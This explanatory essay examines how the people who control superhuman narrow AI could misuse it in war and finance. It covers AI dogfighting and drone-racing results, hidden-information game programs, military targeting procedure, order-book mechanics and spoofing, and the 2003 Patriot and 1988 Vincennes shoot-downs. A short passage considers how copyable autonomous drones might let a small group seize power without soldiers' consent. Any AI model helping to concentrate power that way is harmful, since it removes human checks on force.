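# Misuse of superhuman narrow AI in war and finance by those who control it

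## What superhuman narrow AI is and who controls it

A narrow AI system is one that people build or use for one kind of task, such as flying a fighter, picking out vehicles in aerial video or placing trades. Some of these systems beat skilled people at their task. Armies have run automated air defences since the Cold War and trading firms have let programs place orders for decades, but the range of tasks has grown a great deal. Much of the writing on AI safety concerns makers losing control of their machines. When the people in control misuse a machine, however, it works more or less as ordered, and they cause the harm by giving it a bad aim, ignoring a danger they know about or removing a check that was slowing them down.

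### Better than people at what?

Later papers often use the classification in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that sorts AI systems by breadth and performance. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as a person at most tasks.) The paper calls a system narrow if it handles a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", and general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new ones. It ranks performance against adults who already have the skill, so a writing program is compared only with literate people. The top rank, superhuman, is for systems that outperform every human. It includes Stockfish, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but not Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in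 1997.

Requiring a system to beat a world champion is too strict for war and finance, where tasks such as sorting drone footage have no champions. A looser definition is more useful: a system is superhuman if it does better than skilled people at a stated task on a stated measure. The measure may be accuracy (how often the system is right), speed (how soon it answers) or volume (how many cases it gets through, if need be by running many copies at once). *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building general AI, similarly allows for "quality, speed, and/or other measures". A system can also outperform people without having any new ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) points out that automating what people can already do, and then running it much faster and on a much larger scale, could produce results beyond anything people accomplish.

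A system can be faster than people but less accurate. Maven, the American targeting software, speeds up the search for targets, but in army tests it recognised tanks less reliably than soldiers did. DASH-2, a U.S. Air Force experiment in 2025, is a less clear example. Human staff and AI tools both had to plan strikes on a given set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. The staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and the tools wrote ten in about eight seconds, some 400 times faster per plan, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But not all the machine plans would have worked, and the mistakes were subtle, such as a sensor that did not suit the weather, so they were harder to catch than obvious errors.

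The general who described the results gave no error rate for the staff, but the official U.S. Air Force release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, put the software's accuracy on a par with theirs. It also reports that one algorithm's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time before a fix, and that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A tool that worked at that speed with 70 per cent validity would give its users a bad plan about every two seconds. No staff could find the bad plans that fast, even if the tool's error rate were no higher than their own.

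A follow-up that autumn had very different results. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reported for the Air Force that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable, while people took about 19 minutes and only 48 per cent of their plans passed. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the planners had mostly trained for air operations but faced problems at sea and in electronic warfare. One had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They had to absorb some 20 pages of new material under deliberate time pressure. The company behind the winning tool had cleaned every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The comparison is also between the best of several tools and a typical human result. None of this makes the 97 per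 cent figure false, but whether a tool is "better than people" always depends on which people were tested and under what conditions.

### The people in charge

A controller is a person or body that decides what a system is for, sets its limits, runs it or can stop it. Some controllers set the system's aim, such as a commander who decides which types of target to attack or a trading firm's owner who decides how much to risk. A deployer puts the system into service in a particular place with particular settings, and an operator accepts or rejects its outputs. How much control the operator has depends on the type of system. A decision-support system recommends an action, such as attacking a target, and leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action, so nearly all the control lies with whoever chose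 where and when to activate it.

Other controllers are easier to overlook. An insider, such as an engineer with the right passwords, can alter a model or a threshold without telling the owner. Shah and colleagues want developers to limit how many people can access a model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) on their own authority. The limit is meant to prevent theft, but it would also hinder secret tampering. The supplier who built the system may update it, refuse some uses by contract, or withdraw it. A regulator may also be able to halt it. In finance, an exchange can stop trading within seconds under a rule called a circuit breaker, which applies when prices move too far or too fast. In war, nobody outside the chain of command can stop an air campaign that quickly. Courts and legislatures can act, but usually long afterwards.

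### Misuse, carelessness and accident

AI companies tend to define misuse with outsiders in mind. Shah and colleagues define it as a user instructing the system to cause harm "against the intent of the developer", as when a hacker uses a model to attack a power grid. This definition works for a firm that sells access to strangers, but not for an army that commissions its own targeting system or a bank that writes its own trading program, because there the developer and the user want the same thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves out the developer's intent and counts any deliberate use of AI to cause harm. That is better, but it still excludes controllers who do not want the harm but do not much mind it.

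A fuller definition of misuse covers any harm that follows from a controller's deliberate or reckless choice. A choice is deliberate if the controller means to cause the harm or to break the rule that protects people from it. It is reckless if the controller knows of a serious risk and goes ahead without good reason. Negligence is failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed, and an accident is harm that happens despite reasonable care.

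Accidents, negligence and recklessness can be hard to tell apart from outside. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone in the United States, and commentators blamed its brittle vision software. According to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned that brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive system would make their car look bad beside its competitors. The death would have been an accident if a sensor had failed after proper testing, negligence if the engineers had never thought about what the brake was for, and recklessness if they had understood the danger and accepted it. The crash would look the same in each case, so emails, test reports and testimony about what people knew often matter more than the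 code.

Negligence is hard to classify. In the online discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (x-risk is short for existential risk), one commenter placed negligent but unintended harm somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind noted there that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Negligence falls outside misuse as defined above, but that doesn't make it blameless. When there is little evidence of what someone knew, the question of whether they were negligent or reckless may have to be left open.

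Sometimes harm comes mainly from incentives and competition, and changing any one actor's behaviour would barely reduce the danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this structural risk. Their historical example is the European railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one disputed reading this helped turn a crisis into a world war, even though the railways worked as intended. Their military example is a statement by Bob Work, a former U.S. deputy defence secretary, that America would take up autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". If every government reasons this way, suspicion about a rival may be enough to start them all building such weapons.

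In finance, "systemic risk" usually means the collapse of a whole financial system through linked failures, but the European Union's AI Act uses the term for large-scale harm from general-purpose models. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) points out this difference.

Structural pressure and misuse can occur together. The Uber engineers wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. That pressure explains why they turned off the brake, but they still chose to do it. The pressure also affects the remedy, because if a firm fires the engineers and keeps the pressure, someone will probably turn the brake off again.

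### How the learning, the strike and the trade work

Many of the strongest narrow systems learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. The program observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number, such as points in a game, a hit in a simulated dogfight or the profit on a trade. Training adjusts the program so that actions with better results become more likely. It usually aims to maximise the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where each r is a successive reward and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Researchers trained networks this way to play Atari games from the screen image alone, with no examples of human play, and some of those networks surpassed expert players (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026, *AI and International Security*). The method works best where success is easy to measure, as it is with profit.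 It is harder to measure whether a trade was fair or a strike lawful. Whoever writes the reward makes one of the most important choices about the system, because training does not discourage the program from causing harms that the reward leaves out.

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the commander of an American joint force begins planning strikes by issuing objectives and priorities and deciding who may validate targets. Staff then study possible targets, asking what a building or unit does for the enemy and what would follow from hitting it. They put the evidence in an electronic target folder, which intelligence agencies vet, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*. The air, land and sea commanders nominate targets for a single priority list, which the overall commander or a delegate approves.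 Planners match weapons to targets, the commanders assign forces, crews plan and carry out the mission, and analysts assess the damage to inform the next round. Military lawyers advise throughout, and a no-strike list names protected places. NATO also keeps a no-strike list, but in a reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), Germany noted that some entries are there for policy reasons, so attacking a listed place is not always a breach of law. This process is called deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting handles targets identified too late for the plan, and compresses the work into a quick sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage.

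The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls targeting a command function, which makes the commander responsible whatever the software proposes. Staff can use AI tools early in the process, to find and propose targets. If the tools multiply the proposals tenfold and the number of analysts and lawyers stays the same, each proposal gets a tenth of the attention. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 similarly warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate the targets, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The Pentagon's manual on developing targets says that a lack of due diligence can, in extreme cases, do strategic damage to the United States and its allies, a passage that Aftergood (2016) highlighted in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting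 the Enemy*.

The equivalent on a stock exchange is the order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell each share. Suppose the cheapest sellers offer 200 shares at $100.00 and 400 at $100.01, while the highest bid is $99.98 for 300 shares. Someone who orders 500 shares at the going price gets 200 at $100.00 and 300 at $100.01, and the lowest asking price is now a cent higher. A large sale lowers the highest bid in the same way, and if few bids are waiting, the price can fall a long way in a moment. At any given price, most exchanges fill the earliest order first, so being quick is worth money. This is why traders use algorithmic trading, in which programs choose the price, size or timing of orders. Traders may cancel an order that nobody has yet taken, and they constantly do so for honest reasons. In spoofing, a trader places orders intending to cancel them, to mislead others about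 how much supply or demand there is.

### Whether narrow is enough

Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that AI could cause serious harm before it becomes general. An expert who wants to make a biological weapon needs a model that is strong in biology, but it can be hopeless at everything else. Progress so far has been jagged, with AI superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. If that continues, the first society-wide harms should come from systems that excel in one dangerous area and are mediocre in the rest. The article grants that some risks, including loss of control, depend on general intelligence. Morris and colleagues take a compatible view, since they expect the risks of narrow systems to stem more from what people do.

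The argument works because people supply whatever the machine lacks. An army already has aims, plans, aircraft and a budget. If finding targets is the slow step in its bombing campaign, software that only finds targets can remove that limit. This reliance on what people supply also limits the danger. A list of targets hurts nobody without crews willing to fly, and a trading program needs capital and access to an exchange. Narrow systems mostly add to power that someone already holds. It is harder to say whether they could let a small group do without the crews altogether, and even stage a coup.

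A serious objection to focusing on narrow systems is that general ones may already matter more. Pruet and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, deliberately leave image recognition and late-phase targeting out of their study. They accept that specialised models are changing warfare, but think general ones may change it more, and they argue from history that broad technologies have often shifted the balance of power further than particular weapons did. The marine chronometer, a device for merchant shipping, put distant countries within reach of European navies. They add that general systems are taking over specialised functions, which makes the two kinds harder to separate. OpenAI has an interest in this forecast because it sells general models, but events have largely supported it. In the 2026 war on Iran, U.S. Central Command used Claude, a general model made by Anthropic, through the Maven platform,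 as Kane and Chaudhry (2026) describe in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*.

Dividing AI into narrow and general is a little crude. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to treating generality as either present or absent, and instead propose five levels based on the number and variety of tasks an agent masters. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), today's leading models fall between narrow and general AI because they are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI.

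By late 2026, "narrow" describes an AI system's job more than its design. A general model used only to work on targets within targeting software is in practice a narrow system, and its commander answers for it much as for a purpose-built one. But an operator can give a general model a new task by typing new instructions, so limits agreed at the time of purchase may not last. Its supplier may also keep some control over how customers use it. A purpose-built system is easier to test, because engineers can list most of the situations it will meet. Where trading programs react in millionths of a second, large language models are far too slow, so traders still use small specialised programs.

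The same five questions apply to either sort of machine. What did it do better than people, and was its advantage accuracy, speed or volume? Who controlled it? What did those people choose, and what did they know at the time? Who suffered the harm? What stopped it, or should have?

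## AI that beats trained pilots and war gamers

Organised contests give the best public evidence that machines can beat trained people at tasks close to combat, because they have fixed rules, published scores and, usually, named opponents. They are also easier for the machine than a battle would be, and how much easier depends mostly on what information the organisers give it.

### Dogfights

In a dogfight, two aircraft manoeuvre within sight of each other, each trying to get behind the other and shoot. In August 2020 the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the finals of its AlphaDogfight Trials, for which eight teams had written programs to fight such duels in a simulator. The winning program, from the small defence contractor Heron Systems, then faced an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger. Air & Space Forces Magazine described Banger as an operational pilot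 with more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and a recent graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course. They fought five scenarios with guns only, and the program, which had to stay within the limits of a real F-16, won all five.

Banger, who had watched the earlier heats, delayed defeat for a while with evasive manoeuvres but never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Heron's program had already shot down rival programs 213 times and lost 16 times. The runner-up, which switched between several networks each trained for a different part of a fight, also beat a graduate of the weapons course 5–0, as *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) reports.

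The simulator gave the programs perfect information, which no sensor provides in a real fight. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the project at DARPA, said the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers", Fortune (2020) reported. In remarks quoted by The Next Web (2020), he also said the program might have been exploiting some quirk of the simulator, and called modelling and simulation "doomed to succeed". The set-up favoured the human in one way, because Banger flew with a headset and a joystick and never had to aim while a hard turn drained blood from the brain.

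DARPA then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly. In 12 flights in December 2022, AI programs flew it against simulated opponents, both at close quarters and beyond visual range, according to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory. A safety pilot was on board, and DARPA (2023) acknowledged some differences from the simulator's results. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced that the first fights against a crewed F-16 took place in 2023. Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place, reported 21 test flights and over 100,000 lines of software changes. But Kaye's *US Air Force Reveals First AI vs Human Dogfight* notes that the Air Force would not say who won, so the published victories over pilots all come from simulators.

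By September 2026, AI was routinely flying mock dogfights, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. In July, DARPA (2026) had announced that an AI program was flying an F-16 converted from the standard fleet, supervised by a person who could step in. The next problem is combat beyond visual range. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) explains that this has gradually become the main kind of air combat since the Vietnam War, as missiles and sensors have improved. A program that excels at dogfighting has therefore mastered the less common kind. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, reported some progress. The X-62A made 27 autonomous intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights, and its programs had to work with what a real infrared sensor could pick up.

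One of the officials in charge of the research said in 2024 that it was "not primarily about dogfighting" (Defense News, 2024). Its lessons were meant for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters and can carry out air strikes or reconnaissance. In July 2026 the arms maker Anduril finished the first YFQ-44A, or Fury, to come off its Ohio production line (Shillcock, 2026, *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line*). Late that year, four of the Air Force's uncrewed jets were going through their largest evaluations so far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*.

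### Drone races

Drone racing resembles combat less than a dogfight does, but its results are public and the aircraft are real. Human pilots steer small four-rotor drones through a course of gates, wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. In 2022, Swift, a system from the University of Zurich, raced three champions using a drone with the same weight, shape and propulsion as theirs. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports that Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second. Eight of its ten losses involved a collision with a gate or the opponent, and in the other two the human was faster.

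In races, Swift used only its onboard sensors and computer. It took about 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a command, against an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it could measure its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground cannot feel. The pilots had a better camera, with four times as many frames a second. Swift learned to fly in a simulator, where it earned reward for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in view. A policy trained only in simulation flew badly on real hardware, so the team flew the drone round the actual track while external motion-capture cameras recorded its exact position. They measured how the real sensors and aerodynamics differed from the simulated ones, added those differences to the simulator and trained again. This tuned Swift to that one track, and a change in the lighting could make it fail.

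The organisers of a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 supplied the drones, each with one camera and a motion sensor, and allowed no external tracking. MonoRace, from Delft University of Technology, beat three human world champions in successive knockout rounds. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that *Science Robotics* published the details in October 2026. The heat times in *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) are less one-sided than that headline. MonoRace finished its first two rounds in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds while its opponents failed to finish, and in the final neither drone completed the course. MonoRace was quicker, since two of the beaten champions took between 19.7 and 24.1 seconds in their other heats, but it wasn't especially reliable. An earlier version that won the time trial had completed five of its seven flights,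 and in a separate race between four AI drones, MonoRace, which could not detect other aircraft, flew into one.

A human won the next edition, in January 2026. According to the organiser, A2RL, MinChan Kim beat a drone from a different team, TII Racing, by five races to four after the drone hit a gate in the deciding race. The AI drone was often faster, but it could not recover from a crash as Kim could, one of its engineers told Dajani (2026) in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. Unfamiliar lighting and turbulence from a nearby drone could also disrupt its flight.

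In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) addressed the crowding problem by training drones against varied opponents. Their AI drones finished ahead of a five-time Swiss champion in nearly every race. One on one, they completed all five races, while the champion on average got little more than halfway before crashing. However, the AI drones received every drone's position from motion capture, and Kaufmann and colleagues had called earlier comparisons of that kind unfair to the humans. The best AI drones are now faster than champions on a clear indoor course, but they still struggle to stay in the air when something unexpected happens.

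### Games with hidden pieces

War involves guessing what the enemy has and intends, as well as controlling aircraft. Chess and Go don't test this, because both players see the whole board. In Stratego, each side arranges 40 pieces in secret and tries to capture the other's flag. Players can see where enemy pieces are, but not what they are until opposing pieces meet and the weaker one is removed. Each side can arrange its pieces in more than 10³³ ways, compared with 1,326 possible starting hands for a player in Texas hold'em poker.

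In Stratego, unlike chess, players can't see the ranks of each other's pieces, so the value of a move depends partly on what the opponent will infer from it. A player who advances only strong pieces soon reveals which they are, so a good player sometimes advances a weak one, unpredictably. A player may also sacrifice a piece to identify an opposing one. A commander who sends out scouts or stages a feint faces the same kind of problem, which makes Stratego a better model of war than chess, though still a very simplified one.

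DeepNash, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, learned Stratego by playing against itself, with no examples of human play. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) explain the difficulty of learning this way with a much simpler game, matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. If the first learns to favour heads, the second learns to show tails, so the first switches to tails, and this cycle can repeat for ever. The program needs to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. At equilibrium in the standard version of matching pennies, each player chooses at random with even odds.

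DeepNash's method damps the circling by charging each player for moving away from a reference strategy. If r is the ordinary reward, p the probability that the player now gives to the chosen move and q the probability in the reference strategy, the player receives

r − η log(p/q)

plus a matching term, with the sign reversed, for the opponent's move. The number η sets how heavy the charge is. Under these altered rewards the learning settles at a fixed point. That point is not yet an equilibrium of the real game, so the method makes it the new reference strategy and repeats the process. In simple games the successive points provably approach an equilibrium, and DeepNash uses a large neural network to approximate the same steps in Stratego. It won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, a games site where strong players compete, and came third in the site's rankings.

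That was expert play but not yet superhuman. Ataraxos reached superhuman level in 2025, beating Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes the program, which also learns by self-play but has a second network to guess the hidden pieces. Before each move, it samples plausible arrangements of the opponent's pieces, plays out its options against them and adjusts its strategy. The match was spread over three weeks so that Niemeijer could look for weaknesses, while Ataraxos could not adapt to him. Training cost a few thousand dollars, whereas earlier industrial efforts had spent millions on computing.

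Speed no longer seems to be an obstacle for AI in war games. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that plays Generals.io, a real-time war game with hidden information that gives players less time to think than Stratego does. Training took seven days on four graphics processors. The program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

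### How much carries over to battle

All these machines practised in a simulator that closely matched the contest. The match is exact for a board game, which is fully defined by its rules, and close for a drone or a jet, because engineers can model the physics and measure the model's errors. Nobody has a comparable simulator for a military campaign, which depends on morale, politics and weapons the enemy has kept secret. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which people can build "fast, accurate simulators". The advantage should therefore reach the battlefield first in short physical engagements, such as a missile dodge or a drone's final approach, and much later in the planning of wars.

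Opponents in a contest also keep to the rules. A racing pilot is not allowed to shine a laser into the other drone's camera or move a gate overnight. MonoRace did experience something like jamming by accident, when a cable in the supplied drone picked up interference that spoiled many of the images. It completed the course with half its frames corrupted, but crashed after a flight in which 75 per cent were. An enemy would try to cause that kind of crash. Deception is even harder to rehearse. Ataraxos can cope with bluffs in Stratego, but the rules of that game reveal both pieces when they meet. In war, a commander may never learn whether a tank was a decoy. A program that has practised only against itself may also never have encountered the kind of trick that would defeat it.

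Jamming can also give an autonomous drone an advantage over one flown by a human. A human racing pilot depends on a video link, and if an enemy cuts it, the pilot can't see where the drone is flying. MonoRace has no such link because its camera, computer and piloting software are all on board, and it doesn't use satellite navigation. Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that such fast flight immediately suggests military uses, for defence as well as attack, but hope the main applications will be civilian.

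A machine can win a particular fight without being good at war in general. At 22 metres a second, roughly its top speed, Swift flies about four metres during its 180-millisecond head start over a human pilot, which is easily the difference between a hit and a miss. Crashing also matters less if the drone is cheap and built to hit something. If each drone has the five-in-seven success rate of the MonoRace version that won the time trial, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 1 − (2/7)³, or about 98 per cent. But the failures may not be independent, because three copies of one program will probably fail together in the same fog or against the same decoy, whereas three human pilots might not. A commander can reduce that risk by using the drones only where conditions resemble their training, and attackers often get to choose the conditions.

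### Fewer pilots to train and persuade

Whoever trains the program also decides how much risk it takes. In simulated races, Geles and colleagues found that drones trained to ignore their opponents won most often, even though they crashed in most of their races. Drones trained to avoid collisions were only 0.03 seconds a lap slower and finished far more reliably. The researchers preferred the safer drones but conceded that the riskier ones might be better when only first place counts. A general with plenty of cheap drones could well make that choice, and the people on the ground would have no say.

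The larger gain for a controller is needing fewer people. A pilot like Banger needed more than 2,000 flying hours to become that skilled, and could still have refused an order. The network that steers MonoRace has three layers of 64 artificial neurons and runs on a small flight-control chip. Anyone who has the file can copy it into a thousand drones in an afternoon, without having to persuade any pilots. This could make it easier for a small group to seize power without an army's consent, but for now the machines still need many people to build, arm and repair them, and the Air Force plans to fly its uncrewed jets beside crewed fighters.

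The skills in demand are changing, however. Anduril, which makes the Fury, planned to host a drone race in Columbus, Ohio, in November 2026, according to the Drone Champions League. Entrants would submit software, and every drone would fly itself.

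## Patriot missiles in 2003 and older automated defences

For decades, armies and navies have had weapons that can fire by themselves, mostly to defend against missiles, which may arrive before a crew can identify them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx gun on warships, the U.S. Navy's Aegis combat system and the U.S. Army's Patriot missile batteries among them. These older systems followed rules that engineers had written, whereas the racing drones and Stratego programs learned from experience. The disasters and near-disasters described here came from failures of command and design rather than deliberate misuse, since nobody meant to shoot down a friendly jet or an airliner.

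### Approving a shot or vetoing it

Patriot, which the Army first fielded in 1984, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode the computer helps to find and classify targets, but it cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers call the first mode "in the loop" and the second "on the loop". The difference matters most when the operator is distracted, confused or slow, because if the operator does nothing, the system fires only in automatic mode.

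*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is by an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. Hawley reports that engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that was meant to fight at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there is far more traffic and mistakes are much more likely, so the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to it against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles come in too fast for people to handle each step, and the Army came away very confident in it. Hawley urged caution in a 1992 paper, without success.

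### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado at about 18,000 feet as the aircraft descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crewmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The ministry's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

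The Patriot computer classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they answered an electronic challenge known as identification friend or foe (IFF). One of its categories was the anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules for that category were very broad because they had to cover the many types of anti-radiation missile worldwide, and a jet coming down to land fitted them. The board thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

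The crew's radar screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. They sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and their rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence, so they fired. The target was a Tornado whose IFF had most likely lost power, a fault that the cockpit might not have shown. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had little idea what else was in the sky.

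If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats but had not practised spotting false alarms.

U.S. Central Command put more of the blame on the Tornado. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the command's investigators said the failed IFF had led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft. They found no negligence by the crew, and nobody was disciplined. The British board agreed that an IFF reply would have prevented the shot. But some IFF sets will fail in a war with tens of thousands of flights, so a safe system needs another way to recognise friendly aircraft.

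### The F/A-18

The system let operators only veto a launch, and commanders now wanted a second check before anything fired. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that Patriot could not shoot until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April the system reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found an American F/A-18 returning from a mission. The missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was 30. UPI (2003) reported that in his last email home White had named avoiding American Patriots as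 one of his main concerns.

Central Command's summary, described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account. In this version, two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the centre then ordered two missiles launched. The accounts disagree about what was on the radar and whether anyone meant to fire. They also differ on the aftermath. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, while Central Command said no discipline was warranted.

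Hawley's account explains the mechanism better than Central Command's, though he had opposed the automatic mode for years and was writing long afterwards. The second look failed in both accounts. In Hawley's, an order to get ready became an order to fire without the director realising it. In Central Command's, people took several reports as independent confirmation when the reports may all have shared one error.

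### Why the crews believed the screen

Patriot worked well against ballistic missiles, its main targets in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles hurt anyone. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so enemy missiles were very rare compared with friendly flights.

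A computer that recognised every missile and mistook only one aircraft sortie in 5,000 for a missile would be right about aircraft 99.98 per cent of the time. Over 41,000 sorties, it would still raise about eight false alarms alongside nine real ones, so the chance that any given alarm was real would be only slightly better than even. Patriot's actual record was better, but two of its eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft.

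Crews who had learned to trust the system were unlikely to reason like this. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is also a concern with the targets that Maven recommends. Hawley found that unwarranted trust contributed heavily to both shoot-downs. Monitoring a machine that is almost always right is also very hard. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for help after the war, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." A crew that has not been controlling the system needs more than that minute to work out what is happening. After 1991 the Army had also cut its operators' training and used less experienced crews, although supervising an automated system often takes more skill than running a manual one.

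It is hard to call all this bad luck, because there had been reports of close calls in 1991 and similar mistakes in later tests. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted IFF had performed badly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The published inquiries don't settle how well senior officers understood these warnings, so it remains unclear whether they were reckless or only negligent.

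### Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner bound for Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to attack. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used recordings from the ship's Aegis system, which show that the airliner stayed inside its air corridor, sent its assigned transponder code and climbed throughout. It was at about 13,500 feet when the missiles hit.

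The first error was misidentifying the airliner. Soon after it took off, an operator selected it on his console, but his equipment kept checking for IFF replies around the airfield, which military aircraft also used. He picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and announced an F-14. Later a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although the display at his station showed it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was convinced an attack was under way and unconsciously distorted the data to fit. He may also have confused range with altitude. The captain's main adviser on air threats passed the warning on without looking at the readout in front of him.

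Captain Will Rogers had known about the aircraft for about four minutes but spent most of that time on the gunboats, and he had less than a minute to make the final decision. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was less sure. He pointed out in his endorsement of the Department of Defense report that the false reports of a descent began only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, and that Aegis could not identify aircraft types. The aircraft was also still approaching the ship and had not responded to its warnings.

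There is some evidence that the danger looked smaller to people under less pressure. The captain of USS Sides, another American warship about 18 miles away, noted the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat, partly because it emitted no radar signals. However, his ship was not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was not heading towards it.

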